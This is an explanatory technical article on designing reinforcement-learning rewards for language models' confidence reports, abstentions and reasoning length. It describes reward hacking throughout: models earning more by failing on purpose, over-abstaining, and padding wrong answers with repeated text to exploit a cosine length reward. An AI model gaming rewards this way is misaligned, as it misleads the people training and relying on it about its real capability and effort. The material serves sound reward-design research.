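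A minimal bonus also leaves no safety margin. The squared error with k = 1, the hybrid, and the Overconfidence and Underconfidence families all give a reward of exactly 0 at zero confidence, whether the answer is correct or wrong. If a designer later adds a term that even slightly penalizes correct answers at zero confidence, the reward becomes exploitable.

A second repair is to replace the logarithmic rule with a bounded one. For both the squared error and the spherical score, the gap between a wrong and a correct answer at zero confidence is 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Damani and colleagues state their guarantee for bounded rules, but a rule can pass this check without being bounded. The Brier-log hybrid passes despite its unlimited penalty for a wrong answer near full confidence, because the check depends only on the low end of the confidence scale.

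Designers who want to keep the logarithmic rule can limit the range of confidences. At 1/202, the lowest confidence Tan and colleagues allowed, the logarithmic rule alone gives −5.31 for a correct answer and −0.005 for a wrong one, so a bonus of about 5.31 for correct answers offsets the difference. They kept the bonus at 1 and reduced the weight of the logarithm to k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.188, which has the same effect. A correct answer at the lowest confidence then scores exactly 0, and a wrong one scores −0.0009. Without the limit, V would still decrease as p rises towards 1/203, but the model cannot report a confidence that low.

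The smaller weight is needed to remove the exploit. If k stays at 1, a correct answer at the lowest confidence still scores −4.31 on the same clipped scale. The smaller weight still penalizes misreporting. For an answer with p = 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.029, compared with 0.040 under the squared error with k = 1. Tan and colleagues attribute the idea of truncating the logarithmic rule to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. They also suggest that any weight below about 0.1 would make the exploit unlikely in practice, since V then falls only for success probabilities below about 1 in 22,000.

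Instead of repairing a formula, a designer can start from the slope of V. Choose any function F(c) that is never negative and never decreases, and let A(c) be the area under it from 0 to c. Then set

f(c) = A(c) + (1 − c) · F(c), g(c) = A(c) − c · F(c).

The best payoff is A, and the reward passes both checks. Setting F(c) = 2c gives the squared-error reward with k = 1. Setting F(c) = 0.5 + c gives the same reward with k = 0.5. In that second case, the slope of A at zero is 0.5, which avoids the weak incentive on hard questions.

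### Choosing the break-even point deliberately

Sometimes a designer would rather have the model give up than offer a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right. Tan and colleagues describe a way to set a threshold, t, for the chance of being right, below which the model should give up. They start with a non-hackable reward and subtract f(t) from the reward for correct answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones.

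This places the turning point at t, but the break-even point is higher. Applied to the squared error with k = 1, the construction gives V(p) = (p − t)². For t = 0.3, a certain failure earns 0.09, and an honest attempt earns less than that until p reaches 0.6. A designer who wanted the model to abandon only questions with a chance of success below 30 per cent would therefore give it a reason to abandon any question below 60 per cent.

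Subtracting a constant from only the reward for correct answers puts the break-even point at t. The constant is (V(t) − V(0))/t, calculated with the original reward. For the squared error with k = 1, the constant is t and the new payoff is p² − tp, which is negative below t and positive above it. This applies when the grader marks abstentions as wrong and the model can report zero confidence in them.

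### Separate credit for the answer and the confidence

The repairs so far use a single reward for the whole response. A designer can also reward the answer and the confidence separately, and use each reward to update only its own part of the response. The answer then gets 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong or nonsense, whatever confidence follows it.

Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training it on the squared error alone, with no bonus for correct answers. Accuracy fell to zero when the update applied to the whole response. When the update applied only to the part after the answer, where the model analyses its uncertainty and states its confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0 per cent. Calibration error was then 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the model trained on accuracy and calibration together. The researchers suggest that a model already trained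 for accuracy may be a poor starting point, and that the two goals may support each other when trained jointly.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained a model's answers and its stated confidence at the same time but rewarded them separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. They compare the answers in a group by correctness and use the result to train the model only on the text before the marker. They compare the confidences by how close each comes to a target and use that result only for the text after the marker. The target blends the answer's own correctness score with the share of correct answers in the group, which is a steadier signal than a single score.

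They argue that a combined reward creates a conflict when a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are also more often correct. An update that lowers the model's average confidence will then tend to make correct responses less likely. This doesn't contradict the theorem about V, which concerns where the reward is highest, because their argument is about the direction of the updates on the way there.

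Ma and colleagues' experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model support separation, though the size of the benefit depends on the comparison. Across five sets of maths problems, the separated method had an average accuracy of 60.8 per cent and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5 per cent and 0.139 for Damani and colleagues' combined reward. Accuracy with the 1-or-0 reward was 57.4 per cent when the model had to state its confidence, and 60.4 per cent when the researchers calculated confidence from its word probabilities. The combined reward's accuracy was therefore about one point lower than the first of these figures and four points lower than the second. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from their method, accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent and calibration error about doubled, to 0.258.

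On the two hardest sets, both from the AIME competition, the model trained with the combined reward was less accurate than the 1-or-0 model that stated its confidence. It scored 32.8 per cent against 40.0 on the 2024 problems and 24.1 against 28.3 on the 2025 ones, but did slightly better on the other three sets. The reward is non-hackable, so an incentive to fail cannot explain the losses, but its weak slope at low p might. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, though, so a seven-point difference amounts to about two problems.

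Even with separation, the designer still has to do the first check. Ma and colleagues score confidence by its absolute distance from the target, which has the same fault as the linear rule. Suppose the target gives equal weight to the answer's own mark and the group's accuracy, and the group is large. With p = 0.7, the target is 0.85 for a correct answer and 0.35 for a wrong one, and the best report is 0.85. Using squared distance would make the best report 0.7 without changing the rest of the method.

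The model also has to state its confidence after the answer. If it stated its confidence first, the calibration reward could reinforce an opening "0 per cent" that makes a poor answer more likely. Separation removes the direct reward for failing on purpose, but an update to either part of the response can still change the other because the same network produces both.

### Experts who choose what they forecast

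Economists have studied a similar problem with human experts. Suppose a company asks a consultant which project to pursue and how likely it is to succeed, follows the advice, and pays more the smaller the forecast's squared error. The consultant earns the most by recommending a project that is sure to fail and forecasting its failure. The project corresponds to the model's answer and the forecast to its stated confidence.

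In the standard set-up, an expert forecasts the outcome of every available action, a fixed decision rule uses the forecasts to choose one, and the payment depends on the result of the chosen action. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) defines this set-up formally. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash credit Othman and Sandholm with introducing decision rules into the study of such forecasts. A scoring rule is proper for a decision rule if no false set of forecasts earns more on average than the true one.

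*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) summarises a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule gives the expert the right incentives, even in a slightly relaxed sense. A rule is symmetric if success at confidence c earns the same reward as failure at confidence 1 − c, so that f(c) = g(1 − c). The condition on V explains the result. Symmetry makes f(0) equal to g(1), the reward for a wrong answer at full confidence, which is lower than g(0) under any rule that penalises overconfidence. The squared error, the logarithmic rule and the spherical score are all symmetric, so each needs a bonus for success.

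*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies the set-up closest to a language model. An expert recommends one action and forecasts only its outcome, and the decision maker follows the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payments lead the expert to recommend the best action and forecast its outcome honestly. Tan and colleagues answer the same question for the case with only two outcomes, worth 1 and 0 to the decision maker, so a complete answer to the general question must contain their 2026 theorem as a special case. They do not cite the earlier work. Their theorem is probably best understood as a simple case of an older problem, worked out in a form that people who train language models can use.

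The connection also suggests how to handle partial credit, which Tan and colleagues leave for future work. In the construction from F, a score u between 0 and 1 replaces the mark, and the model reports m, the score it expects. The reward is A(m) + F(m) · (u − m). Because A is convex, an honest report gives the highest expected reward for any given answer. With honest reports, an answer with a higher expected score never gets a lower expected reward.

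*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers an expert who has a personal interest in the decision and may skew the forecast to influence it. The payment then also has to offset that interest. A model is in a similar position if some other part of its reward depends on which answer it gives.

In the economic problem, a company never learns how the projects it rejected would have turned out. *Beyond Self-Resolution* identifies this as the reason ordinary scoring rules fail, since the advice determines which outcomes can be observed. A grader with a reference answer avoids this problem because it can mark any answer, including ones the model did not choose. A designer can therefore train the confidence on a fixed set of answers that the model cannot change, and on those answers the squared error alone is safe.

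## Rewarding "I don't know"

When a reward has only two formulas, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, the grader usually marks "I don't know" as wrong. A designer can add a third outcome with its own reward, which gives the model a legitimate way to give up. The designer then has to decide how low the success probability, p, should be before giving up has a higher expected reward than answering.

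### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

The best-known three-outcome rule is a proposal for marking tests, from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that most benchmarks reward guessing, as the 1-or-0 reward does, because they count an abstention as wrong. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so this incentive affects models even when the training reward doesn't include it.

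On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly. More capable models would not remove the problem, because some questions, such as the date of someone's unlisted birthday, have answers that no one could find.

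Kalai and colleagues also explain where the guesses come from. Before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and it can't learn a pattern for a fact that appears there only once. They prove, in a simplified setting, that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

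### The penalty rule

Pick a threshold, t, for the lowest success probability at which an answer is still welcome. Under the rule, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). An attempt then earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Since 1 − t is positive, answering earns at least as much as abstaining exactly when p ≥ t.

For a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model has a p = 0.8 chance of being correct, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. With p = 0.6, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain and score 0. Giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, and Kalai and colleagues find this version easier to explain.

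They want each test question to state the penalty, and they tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple precaution, in which each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary marking, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer watching accuracy would reject it. With the penalty stated, the precaution improved the score at every threshold they tried. (At t = 0, where abstaining is pointless, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.) Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

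Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found in *Honesty over Accuracy* that leading models almost never abstained on maths, medical and science questions, even when the prompt warned of severe penalties. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. The difference may come from the questions or the models, but in both studies stating a penalty in the prompt had too little effect, which is a reason to put the penalty into training.

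### Training with one fixed penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues train with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at λ/(1 + λ). They train a separate model for each value of λ. When a model abstains, they either pass the question to the next model in a chain or ask the same model again. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fix the penalty at 1, so the threshold is 0.5.

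Under this rule, a deliberately wrong answer is always worse than abstaining, because it earns −λ and an abstention earns 0. The problem is now below the threshold, where the best expected reward, V(p), is 0 whatever p is. With t = 0.75, for example, a model gains no reward by improving p from 0.1 to 0.6. A high threshold early in training could therefore lead the model to stop attempting questions it might have learned to answer. If all eight responses to a question are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the update reinforces none of them, so the model can resume learning from that question only if it later happens to attempt an answer.

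The group update also relies on an estimate of p from only a few attempts. Since an abstention earns 0, the update makes abstaining more likely exactly when the group's average reward is negative. With a penalty of 1, that happens when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Suppose p = 0.6, so the model should answer, and seven of its eight responses are attempts. Wrong answers will outnumber correct ones in 29 per cent of such groups, and the update will then make "I don't know" more likely. These errors average out only if the model keeps attempting the question.

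Wei and colleagues found that abstention quickly fell to almost nothing under the 1-or-0 reward, but with the third outcome, the model kept abstaining to a meaningful extent. Abstention became less common over training in groups that contained at least one correct answer, and more common where the reward favoured it.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A single fixed threshold doesn't suit every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up a lift's capacity limit. A designer might therefore vary the threshold t during training, state it in each prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match, so that one model learns to follow whatever threshold the user sets.

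In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this on maths problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, and it failed. The model abstained about equally often whatever threshold was in the prompt. It also abstained too much at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and its accuracy there often fell below that of a model trained with the 1-or-0 reward. They blamed noise from training on many thresholds at once.

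*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation. The update that Wu and colleagues used divides each group's rewards by their spread. Take a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions. A wrong answer loses 9 points at t = 0.9 and 0.11 points at t = 0.1. After the division, each abstention has a weight of +1.73 in the update and each wrong answer −0.58 at both thresholds, so the size of the penalty no longer affects the update. Without the division, an abstention has a weight of +6.75 at t = 0.9 and +0.08 at t = 0.1.

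The penalty still makes a difference in groups that mix correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but these groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 did not help. When He and colleagues removed the division, the model began to respond to the threshold.

They also had to control the very large penalties near t = 1. Multiplying all three rewards by 1 − t gives 1 − t, 0 and −t, which leaves the break-even point at t and keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Training with these rewards from the start failed because the model again treated all thresholds alike. Starting with the original penalties and moving gradually to the scaled ones worked best. Adding t to the scaled rewards gives the version with 1, t and 0, so the two ways of writing the rule have the same optimal policy. But a designer who varies t cannot assume that they train equally well.

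The resulting 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49 per cent at 0.9, averaged over eight test sets. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, which is still about nine points below the 90 per cent the user asked for at the higher threshold.

The shortfall was worst on factual recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the model got only 4.75 per cent right when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, it still guessed too often. With 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one, it averaged −0.107 over ten values of the threshold t, while abstaining every time would have scored 0. At t = 0, the model's accuracy over all eight sets was within a point of the 1-or-0 model's, so the over-abstention that Wu and colleagues saw at that threshold had disappeared.

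### Averaging the rule over thresholds

Wu and colleagues' own solution was to let the model state a confidence, c, and apply the threshold, t, afterwards. The answer stands if c ≥ t and otherwise counts as an abstention. (One sentence in their introduction reverses this.) During training, the reward is the average of what the penalty rule would give over many thresholds.

With thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, an answer with c = 0.6 counts as given at the first two and as an abstention at the third. If it is correct, it earns 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67. If it is wrong, it earns −0.33, −1 and 0, an average of −0.44.

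Honest reporting (c = p) is optimal because it leads to the better decision at every threshold t. The model also cannot gain by failing deliberately, because its best expected reward at each threshold is the larger of 0 and (p − t)/(1 − t), which never falls as p rises. The average across thresholds therefore never falls either.

A designer can give some thresholds more weight than others. With a weight of w(t), the reward for a correct answer is the area under w from 0 to c:

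f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt, g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

Equal weights give f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), the Brier-log hybrid. *BAS* (Sean Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses threshold averaging to evaluate models and reports that models with similar calibration errors can score very differently because of a few highly overconfident mistakes.

The rule's scaling affects the result. If the designer averages the scaled version with equal weights, where a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one earns −t, the resulting rewards are c − c²/2 and −c²/2. As He and colleagues prove, this is exactly half of the squared-error reward with 1 point for a correct answer. Jiayun Wu and colleagues get the full reward because their scale is twice as wide. The hybrid punishes confident errors much more because the unscaled penalties grow without limit near t = 1.

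Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every smooth non-hackable reward is the sum of a threshold average, a fixed bonus for correct answers (which may be zero), and a constant that all answers receive. They call these rewards weakly non-hackable because the definition allows ties between honest and dishonest reports. The 1-or-0 reward is one of them, with no weight on any threshold and a bonus of 1.

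A designer can use the theorem to interpret an existing reward. The weight is the slope of f, so w(t) = f′(t), and the bonus is f(0) − g(0). The squared error with k = 1 has weight 2(1 − t) and no bonus, so it gives the most weight to users with low thresholds. With k = 2 the weight doubles to 4(1 − t), but the bonus is −1. That reward is a sound threshold average minus one point for every correct answer, and this deduction creates the exploit. The logarithmic rule has weight 1/t, whose total is infinite near t = 0, so no finite bonus repairs it unless the designer cuts off the lowest confidences.

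### Stated confidence compared with a stated threshold

When models used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain, Wu and colleagues' small model improved its ratio of correct to wrong answers by more than GPT-5 did on a hard set of maths problems (0.806 against 0.207 on a logarithmic scale). Each gain is relative to the same model answering every question, so the small model didn't necessarily make fewer errors than GPT-5. On SimpleQA, its calibration error matched that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was much less accurate. But a model with so few correct answers could get a calibration error that low by reporting a confidence near zero every time.

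He and colleagues compared their method with the reward of Damani and colleagues, using an outside threshold on the stated confidence to decide between answering and "I don't know". The score below again gives 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one, averaged over ten thresholds t with all questions pooled.

| Model size | Training | Accuracy when answering everything (%) | Average score |
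|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1-or-0 | 58.2 | 0.167 |
| 4 billion | Stated confidence | 57.4 | 0.235 |
| 4 billion | Threshold in prompt | 57.4 | 0.214 |
| 30 billion | 1-or-0 | 64.0 | 0.195 |
| 30 billion | Stated confidence | 64.2 | 0.236 |
| 30 billion | Threshold in prompt | 64.1 | 0.261 |

Each method won at one model size, and each figure comes from a single training run, so there is no clear winner. He and colleagues also report how far accuracy fell short of the threshold on average. The small model with stated confidence looks much worse on this measure, at 0.090 against 0.013, but much of the gap is probably an artefact. The measure counts accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, and 0.090 is exactly the score of a model that meets every threshold up to 0.8 and abstains on everything at 0.9.

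However, the model trained on stated confidence always reported values to one decimal place, so moving the threshold from 0.82 to 0.88 would change nothing. The other model responded to threshold changes of 0.01.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) argue in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* that scoring each reported confidence in isolation pushes the reports towards 0 and 1, leaving too little distinction among the most confident answers, where a cautious user needs it. Their method pools answers from different questions, finds the lowest confidence cut-off that keeps errors within a chosen limit, and rewards correct answers for being above it and wrong ones for being below. On maths problems, the share of questions a model could answer with at most 5 per cent errors rose from 0.8 to 42.4 per cent.

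The size of that jump depends partly on the measure. If a model gives its top confidence to a large batch of answers and 6 per cent of them are wrong, the share drops to zero at once. With the cut-off held fixed, the paper's reward on its own also fails the test for honest confidence in the same way as the linear rule, because the best report is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below. The training adds separate rewards for varied confidence values, which may be what keeps the model from reporting only 0 or 1. A designer can use the resulting numbers to rank answers, but would need to check them before reading them as probabilities.

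### Paying for abstention separately

A confidence reward can also allow a third outcome, "I don't know". If the grader marks this as wrong, a non-hackable reward gives the model no reason to abstain rather than guess, and the user has to recognise a poor answer from its low confidence. If abstention has its own reward, the model should abstain whenever that reward exceeds V(p). To place the threshold at t, the designer has to set the abstention reward to V(t), which usually differs from t.

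With the squared error and k = 1, V(p) = p². If a designer sets the reward for "I don't know" to 0.5, expecting a threshold of 0.5, the actual threshold is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. A threshold of 0.5 requires a reward of 0.5² = 0.25.

| Reward | Abstaining earns more when p is below |
|---|---|
| 1-or-0, "I don't know" marked wrong | never |
| 1-or-0, 0.25 for "I don't know" | 0.25 |
| 1 if correct, −1 if wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | 0.5 |
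| 1 if correct, −3 if wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | 0.75 |
| Squared error with k = 1, "I don't know" marked wrong | never |
| Squared error with k = 1, 0.25 for "I don't know" | 0.5 |
| Squared error with k = 1, 0.5 for "I don't know" | 0.71 |

Whether a row makes the model too cautious depends on the user. Suppose someone wants any answer that has at least an even chance of being right. With the −3 penalty, the model will give them a false "I don't know" whenever p is between 0.5 and 0.75. Under the second row, it will give them unwanted guesses whenever p is between 0.25 and 0.5.

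The reward for saying "I don't know" can also depend on the question. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took questions on which an 8-billion-parameter model had answered "I don't know" and sampled more responses to each. On many questions, most of these responses were wrong, so abstaining was appropriate. On some, more than half were correct, and on a few, nearly all were. A fixed reward gives the model the same credit for abstaining in all these cases.

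Their reward uses the other responses in the group to estimate whether the model could have answered correctly. Suppose a group has two abstentions and six attempts. If one attempt is correct and five are wrong, the estimated probability that the model's accuracy is below 0.5 is about 94 per cent, and each abstention earns +0.44. If five are correct and one is wrong, each abstention earns −0.44. An attempt earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, minus half the squared error of its confidence. Confidence here is the average probability the model gave to each piece of text it wrote.

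This makes an abstention's reward depend on other responses, which opens a small loophole. Eight abstentions receive a total reward of 0. If one of them becomes a wrong answer with confidence 0.8, it receives −1.32, but the other seven then receive 0.25 each, and the group's total rises to 0.43. Training is unlikely to find the loophole, because the update lowers the wrong answer's probability without crediting it for the other responses' gains. A method that rewarded the group as a whole might find it.

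Zhang and colleagues report that calibration error fell by 30.8 per cent on average across two models and three datasets, and that precision rose. But several of their measures can improve when a model abstains too often. They compute precision and calibration error only on the questions the model answered, and their truthfulness score counts every abstention as a success, so a model that never answered would score 100 per cent. Their effective reliability score, which balances correct answers against wrong ones, is a better guide. A designer should also make the model answer the questions it declined and count how many it gets right. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues sampled further responses, but they still allowed "I don't know" and left out questions on which every further response was an abstention, so the test could miss the questions the model declined most consistently.

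### Questions that have no answer

Tan and colleagues left open whether a model should confidently answer "not enough information" or give its best guess with near-zero confidence when the documents supplied with a question do not contain the answer.

The argument for a confident "Unknown" is that it gives the user information that a low confidence score does not. A confidence of 0.05 could mean that the question is too hard for this model or that nobody could answer it from these documents, and the user should look for more documents only in the second case. Training on guesses also doesn't discourage the model from inventing answers, because when every specific answer is wrong, "Unknown" and an invented name earn the same reward at zero confidence.

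To reward a confident reply of "not enough information", the designer needs to label which questions are unanswerable so that the grader can mark the reply correct on those. These labels are easy to get wrong. Developers often create unanswerable questions by removing relevant paragraphs, but a model may remember the fact from earlier training. In Tan and colleagues' modified HotpotQA, a small model trained with the 1-or-0 reward still correctly answered 21 per cent of the hardest group, presumably the questions with the most evidence missing. A grader that expected "not enough information" on those questions would have penalised the correct answers.

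"Not enough information" can also become a safe default. Suppose 30 per cent of some type of question are unanswerable, the model cannot tell which, and its best guess is right 20 per cent of the time. "Not enough information" is then the answer most likely to be correct, so a strictly non-hackable reward leads the model to give it every time, with a confidence of 0.3. That confidence is accurate, but 70 per cent of the replies are false.

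A low-confidence guess doesn't require labels for which questions are unanswerable, and it leaves the decision to the user, who may find even a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right useful. But the user has to notice the stated confidence. A confident reply that the question is unanswerable suits systems that answer from a fixed set of documents, where people can check whether the evidence is there. For open questions, "unanswerable" mostly means that this model doesn't know, so it is easier to correctly grade a guess with an honest confidence level or an abstention with its own reward.

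## Rewards for length, self-checking and admissions

Besides the answer and the confidence stated with it, developers may score a model on the length of its reasoning, the grade it gives its own work, or whether it admits to having cut corners. Any of these rewards can create an incentive to fail on purpose, and the second check extends to all of them with little extra work.

Call the reported or displayed feature z. The model receives f(z) if its answer is correct and g(z) if it is wrong, so its best payoff at success probability p is

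V(p) = the maximum over z of p · f(z) + (1 − p) · g(z).

### The general condition

V never falls as p rises if and only if some value of z that gives the highest reward for a wrong answer gives at least as much reward for a correct one. A designer can check this by finding the z with the highest g(z) and confirming that f(z) is at least as large. If several values of z tie for the highest g(z), only one of them needs to meet this condition.

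The proof starts by showing that V is convex. For any fixed z, the expected reward is a straight line in p from g(z) at p = 0 to f(z) at p = 1, and V is the upper edge of all these lines.

Suppose a value z₀ passes. Its line starts at V(0), because z₀ gives the highest reward for a wrong answer, and it does not slope downwards. V is never below this line, so V(p) ≥ V(0) for every p. V also never decreases. For any two success probabilities p₁ < p₂, convexity makes V(p₁) at most a weighted average of V(0) and V(p₂). Since V(0) ≤ V(p₂), that average is at most V(p₂), so V(p₁) ≤ V(p₂).

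Now suppose that no value passes. Then every line that starts at V(0) slopes downwards, and every other line starts below V(0) and can only reach it at some positive p. If z has finitely many values, there is a smallest such p, and all the lines lie below V(0) between 0 and that point. V is therefore lower there than at 0, so a model with such a small chance of success gets more reward by failing.

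In practice z has finitely many values, because models report confidence in whole percentages and write whole numbers of words. If a formula approaches its highest reward for a wrong answer but never reaches it, as the unclipped logarithmic rule does when confidence nears zero, the designer compares the limits.

The confidence theorem of Tan and colleagues is the case where z is the stated confidence. Under a proper scoring rule, g never rises with confidence, so a wrong answer earns the most reward at z = 0 and the condition becomes f(0) ≥ g(0). The general version doesn't require honest reports, so a designer can also apply it to a reward that failed the first check.

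A single z can include several features, such as length and confidence, and a designer should test the complete reward because terms that pass separately can fail together. The squared-error reward with 1 point for a correct answer passes, but with no margin. Suppose a designer adds 0.1 for long reasoning on wrong answers, to encourage effort. A wrong answer now earns the most, 0.1, when it is long and has zero confidence. A correct answer with the same length and confidence earns 0, so the combined reward fails, and giving up earns more than trying whenever p is below 0.1.

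### Assumptions about effort and difficulty

The test assumes that p stays fixed as z varies. This is reasonable for a confidence stated after the answer, but longer reasoning often makes a correct answer more likely. Deliberate failure still cannot earn more than an honest attempt if the model can make that attempt with the feature z₀, because the attempt then earns at least V(0). But a z that makes the model less accurate may earn more than one that makes it more accurate. For example, a reward of 2 for a short correct answer, 1 for a long correct answer and 0 for any wrong answer passes the test. If longer reasoning raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, the short answer still earns more on average, 1.0 against 0.8.

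The test also assumes that the model can fail whenever it likes, which a true-or-false format may prevent.

A third assumption is that trying carries no penalty. If an honest attempt loses more points than giving up, V(p) has to exceed V(0) by at least the difference for the attempt to be worthwhile. A model doesn't get tired, so trying carries a penalty only where the training set-up imposes one, most often for length. Suppose every response loses 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), and a worked solution takes 2,000 tokens. An attempt then loses 0.2 points, while answering "Unknown" loses almost none.

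The damage this does depends on how steeply V rises from zero. Under the 1-or-0 reward, giving up scores higher than continuing when p is below 0.2. Under the squared error with 1 point for a correct answer, V(p) = p², and the threshold is about 0.45. Raising the reward for a correct answer to 1.5 points lowers the threshold to about 0.26. Adding a length penalty can therefore make a reward that passes exactly fail by a wide margin.

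Applying the length penalty only to correct answers removes the incentive to give up. Under the 1-or-0 reward, the same 2,000-token attempt then earns 0.8p on average, which is more than the 0 for giving up whenever p is above zero. The drawback is that wrong answers can be long without being penalized for it.

Selective hacking also requires the model to tell hard questions from easy ones. The earlier training set has five questions at p = 0.4 and five at p = 0.7, with a reward that weights the squared error by 2. If the model cannot tell them apart, its best estimate of its chance on each question is 0.55. The highest expected reward for attempting a question is then V(0.55) = 0.055, which is more than the 0 for giving up, so it attempts all ten. Once it can tell them apart, it gets more reward by giving up on the five hard ones. The exploit can therefore appear late in a training run,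 or only in a stronger model, without any change to the reward.

Results from Tan and colleagues fit this explanation. With the squared error weighted by 2, their Qwen 2.5 model lost almost no accuracy on BigMath's maths problems. Even in the hardest third, it answered 31.9 per cent correctly, compared with 32.3 per cent under the 1-or-0 reward. Both figures are far below the break-even point of 50 per cent. On the modified HotpotQA, the same reward cut accuracy from 21.0 to 9.6 per cent on the hardest group and from 62.7 to 53.0 per cent on the easiest. A question with missing paragraphs probably looks hard from the start, while a hard maths problem may look easy until the model has tried it. This is only a plausible reading, because the researchers leave the exact conditions for hacking to future work.

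### Short when right, long when wrong

Some length rewards are higher for shorter correct answers and for longer wrong ones. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed one in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* to replace the plain reward of 1 for a correct answer, under which two models wrote longer and longer reasoning until it reached the length limit, and their accuracy fell.

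Their cosine reward ranks any correct answer above any wrong one. Among correct answers it favours the shorter, which saves computing time. Among wrong answers it favours the longer, so that the model thinks for longer when it is less likely to succeed. Let L be the length of the response, and let

s = ½ · (1 + cos(π · L / limit)),

which falls smoothly from 1 for an empty response to 0 at the limit. With the values they used in most of their runs, the reward is

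f(L) = 1 + s, g(L) = −10s.

The reward for a correct answer falls from 2 to 1 as the response gets longer, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. A response that hits the length limit, usually 14,336 tokens, gets −10. The printed formula has its arguments in the wrong order, which swaps the rewards for the shortest and longest responses, but the accompanying definitions make the intended order clear.

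The reward passes the wrong-answer test. A wrong answer pays best just short of the limit, where it earns about 0, and a correct answer of that length earns about 1. The expected reward at success probability p is

p + s · (11p − 10).

If p is above 10/11, or about 0.91, the bracket is positive and the model earns the most with the shortest possible response. For any lower p it earns the most by writing until just before the limit. Expected rewards when length has no effect on p:

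| Length of response | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | −6.40 | −2.80 | 1.40 |
| Half the limit | −3.05 | −1.10 | 1.18 |
| 90 per cent of the limit | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Just under the limit | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The model never gains by being wrong, but it can gain by padding its answers. At p = 0.6, padding a very short answer to nearly the full length adds 3.4 points without improving the answer. Stopping at 90 per cent of the limit gives up less than 0.1 of that, so the model doesn't need precise control over its length.

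Yeo and colleagues observed that, with enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also explored fewer alternatives, judging by how often it wrote the word "alternatively,". The pressure to lengthen was greater when accuracy in training was low, which agrees with the formula for the gain from padding, 10 − 11p.

Their safeguard was a repetition penalty. Each token lost 0.05 points if it was part of a run of 40 tokens that had already occurred in the response. Without discounting, 200 repeated tokens lost 10 points, the most a wrong answer could gain by growing from nothing to the length limit. The penalty worked better when they discounted it, so that it fell mainly on the repeated text and the text just before it. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was then 58.0 per cent, compared with 55.7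 without discounting and 50.4 before reinforcement learning. Overall, the penalty made responses shorter and improved results. It detects only exact repetition, so a model could still pad with reworded text.

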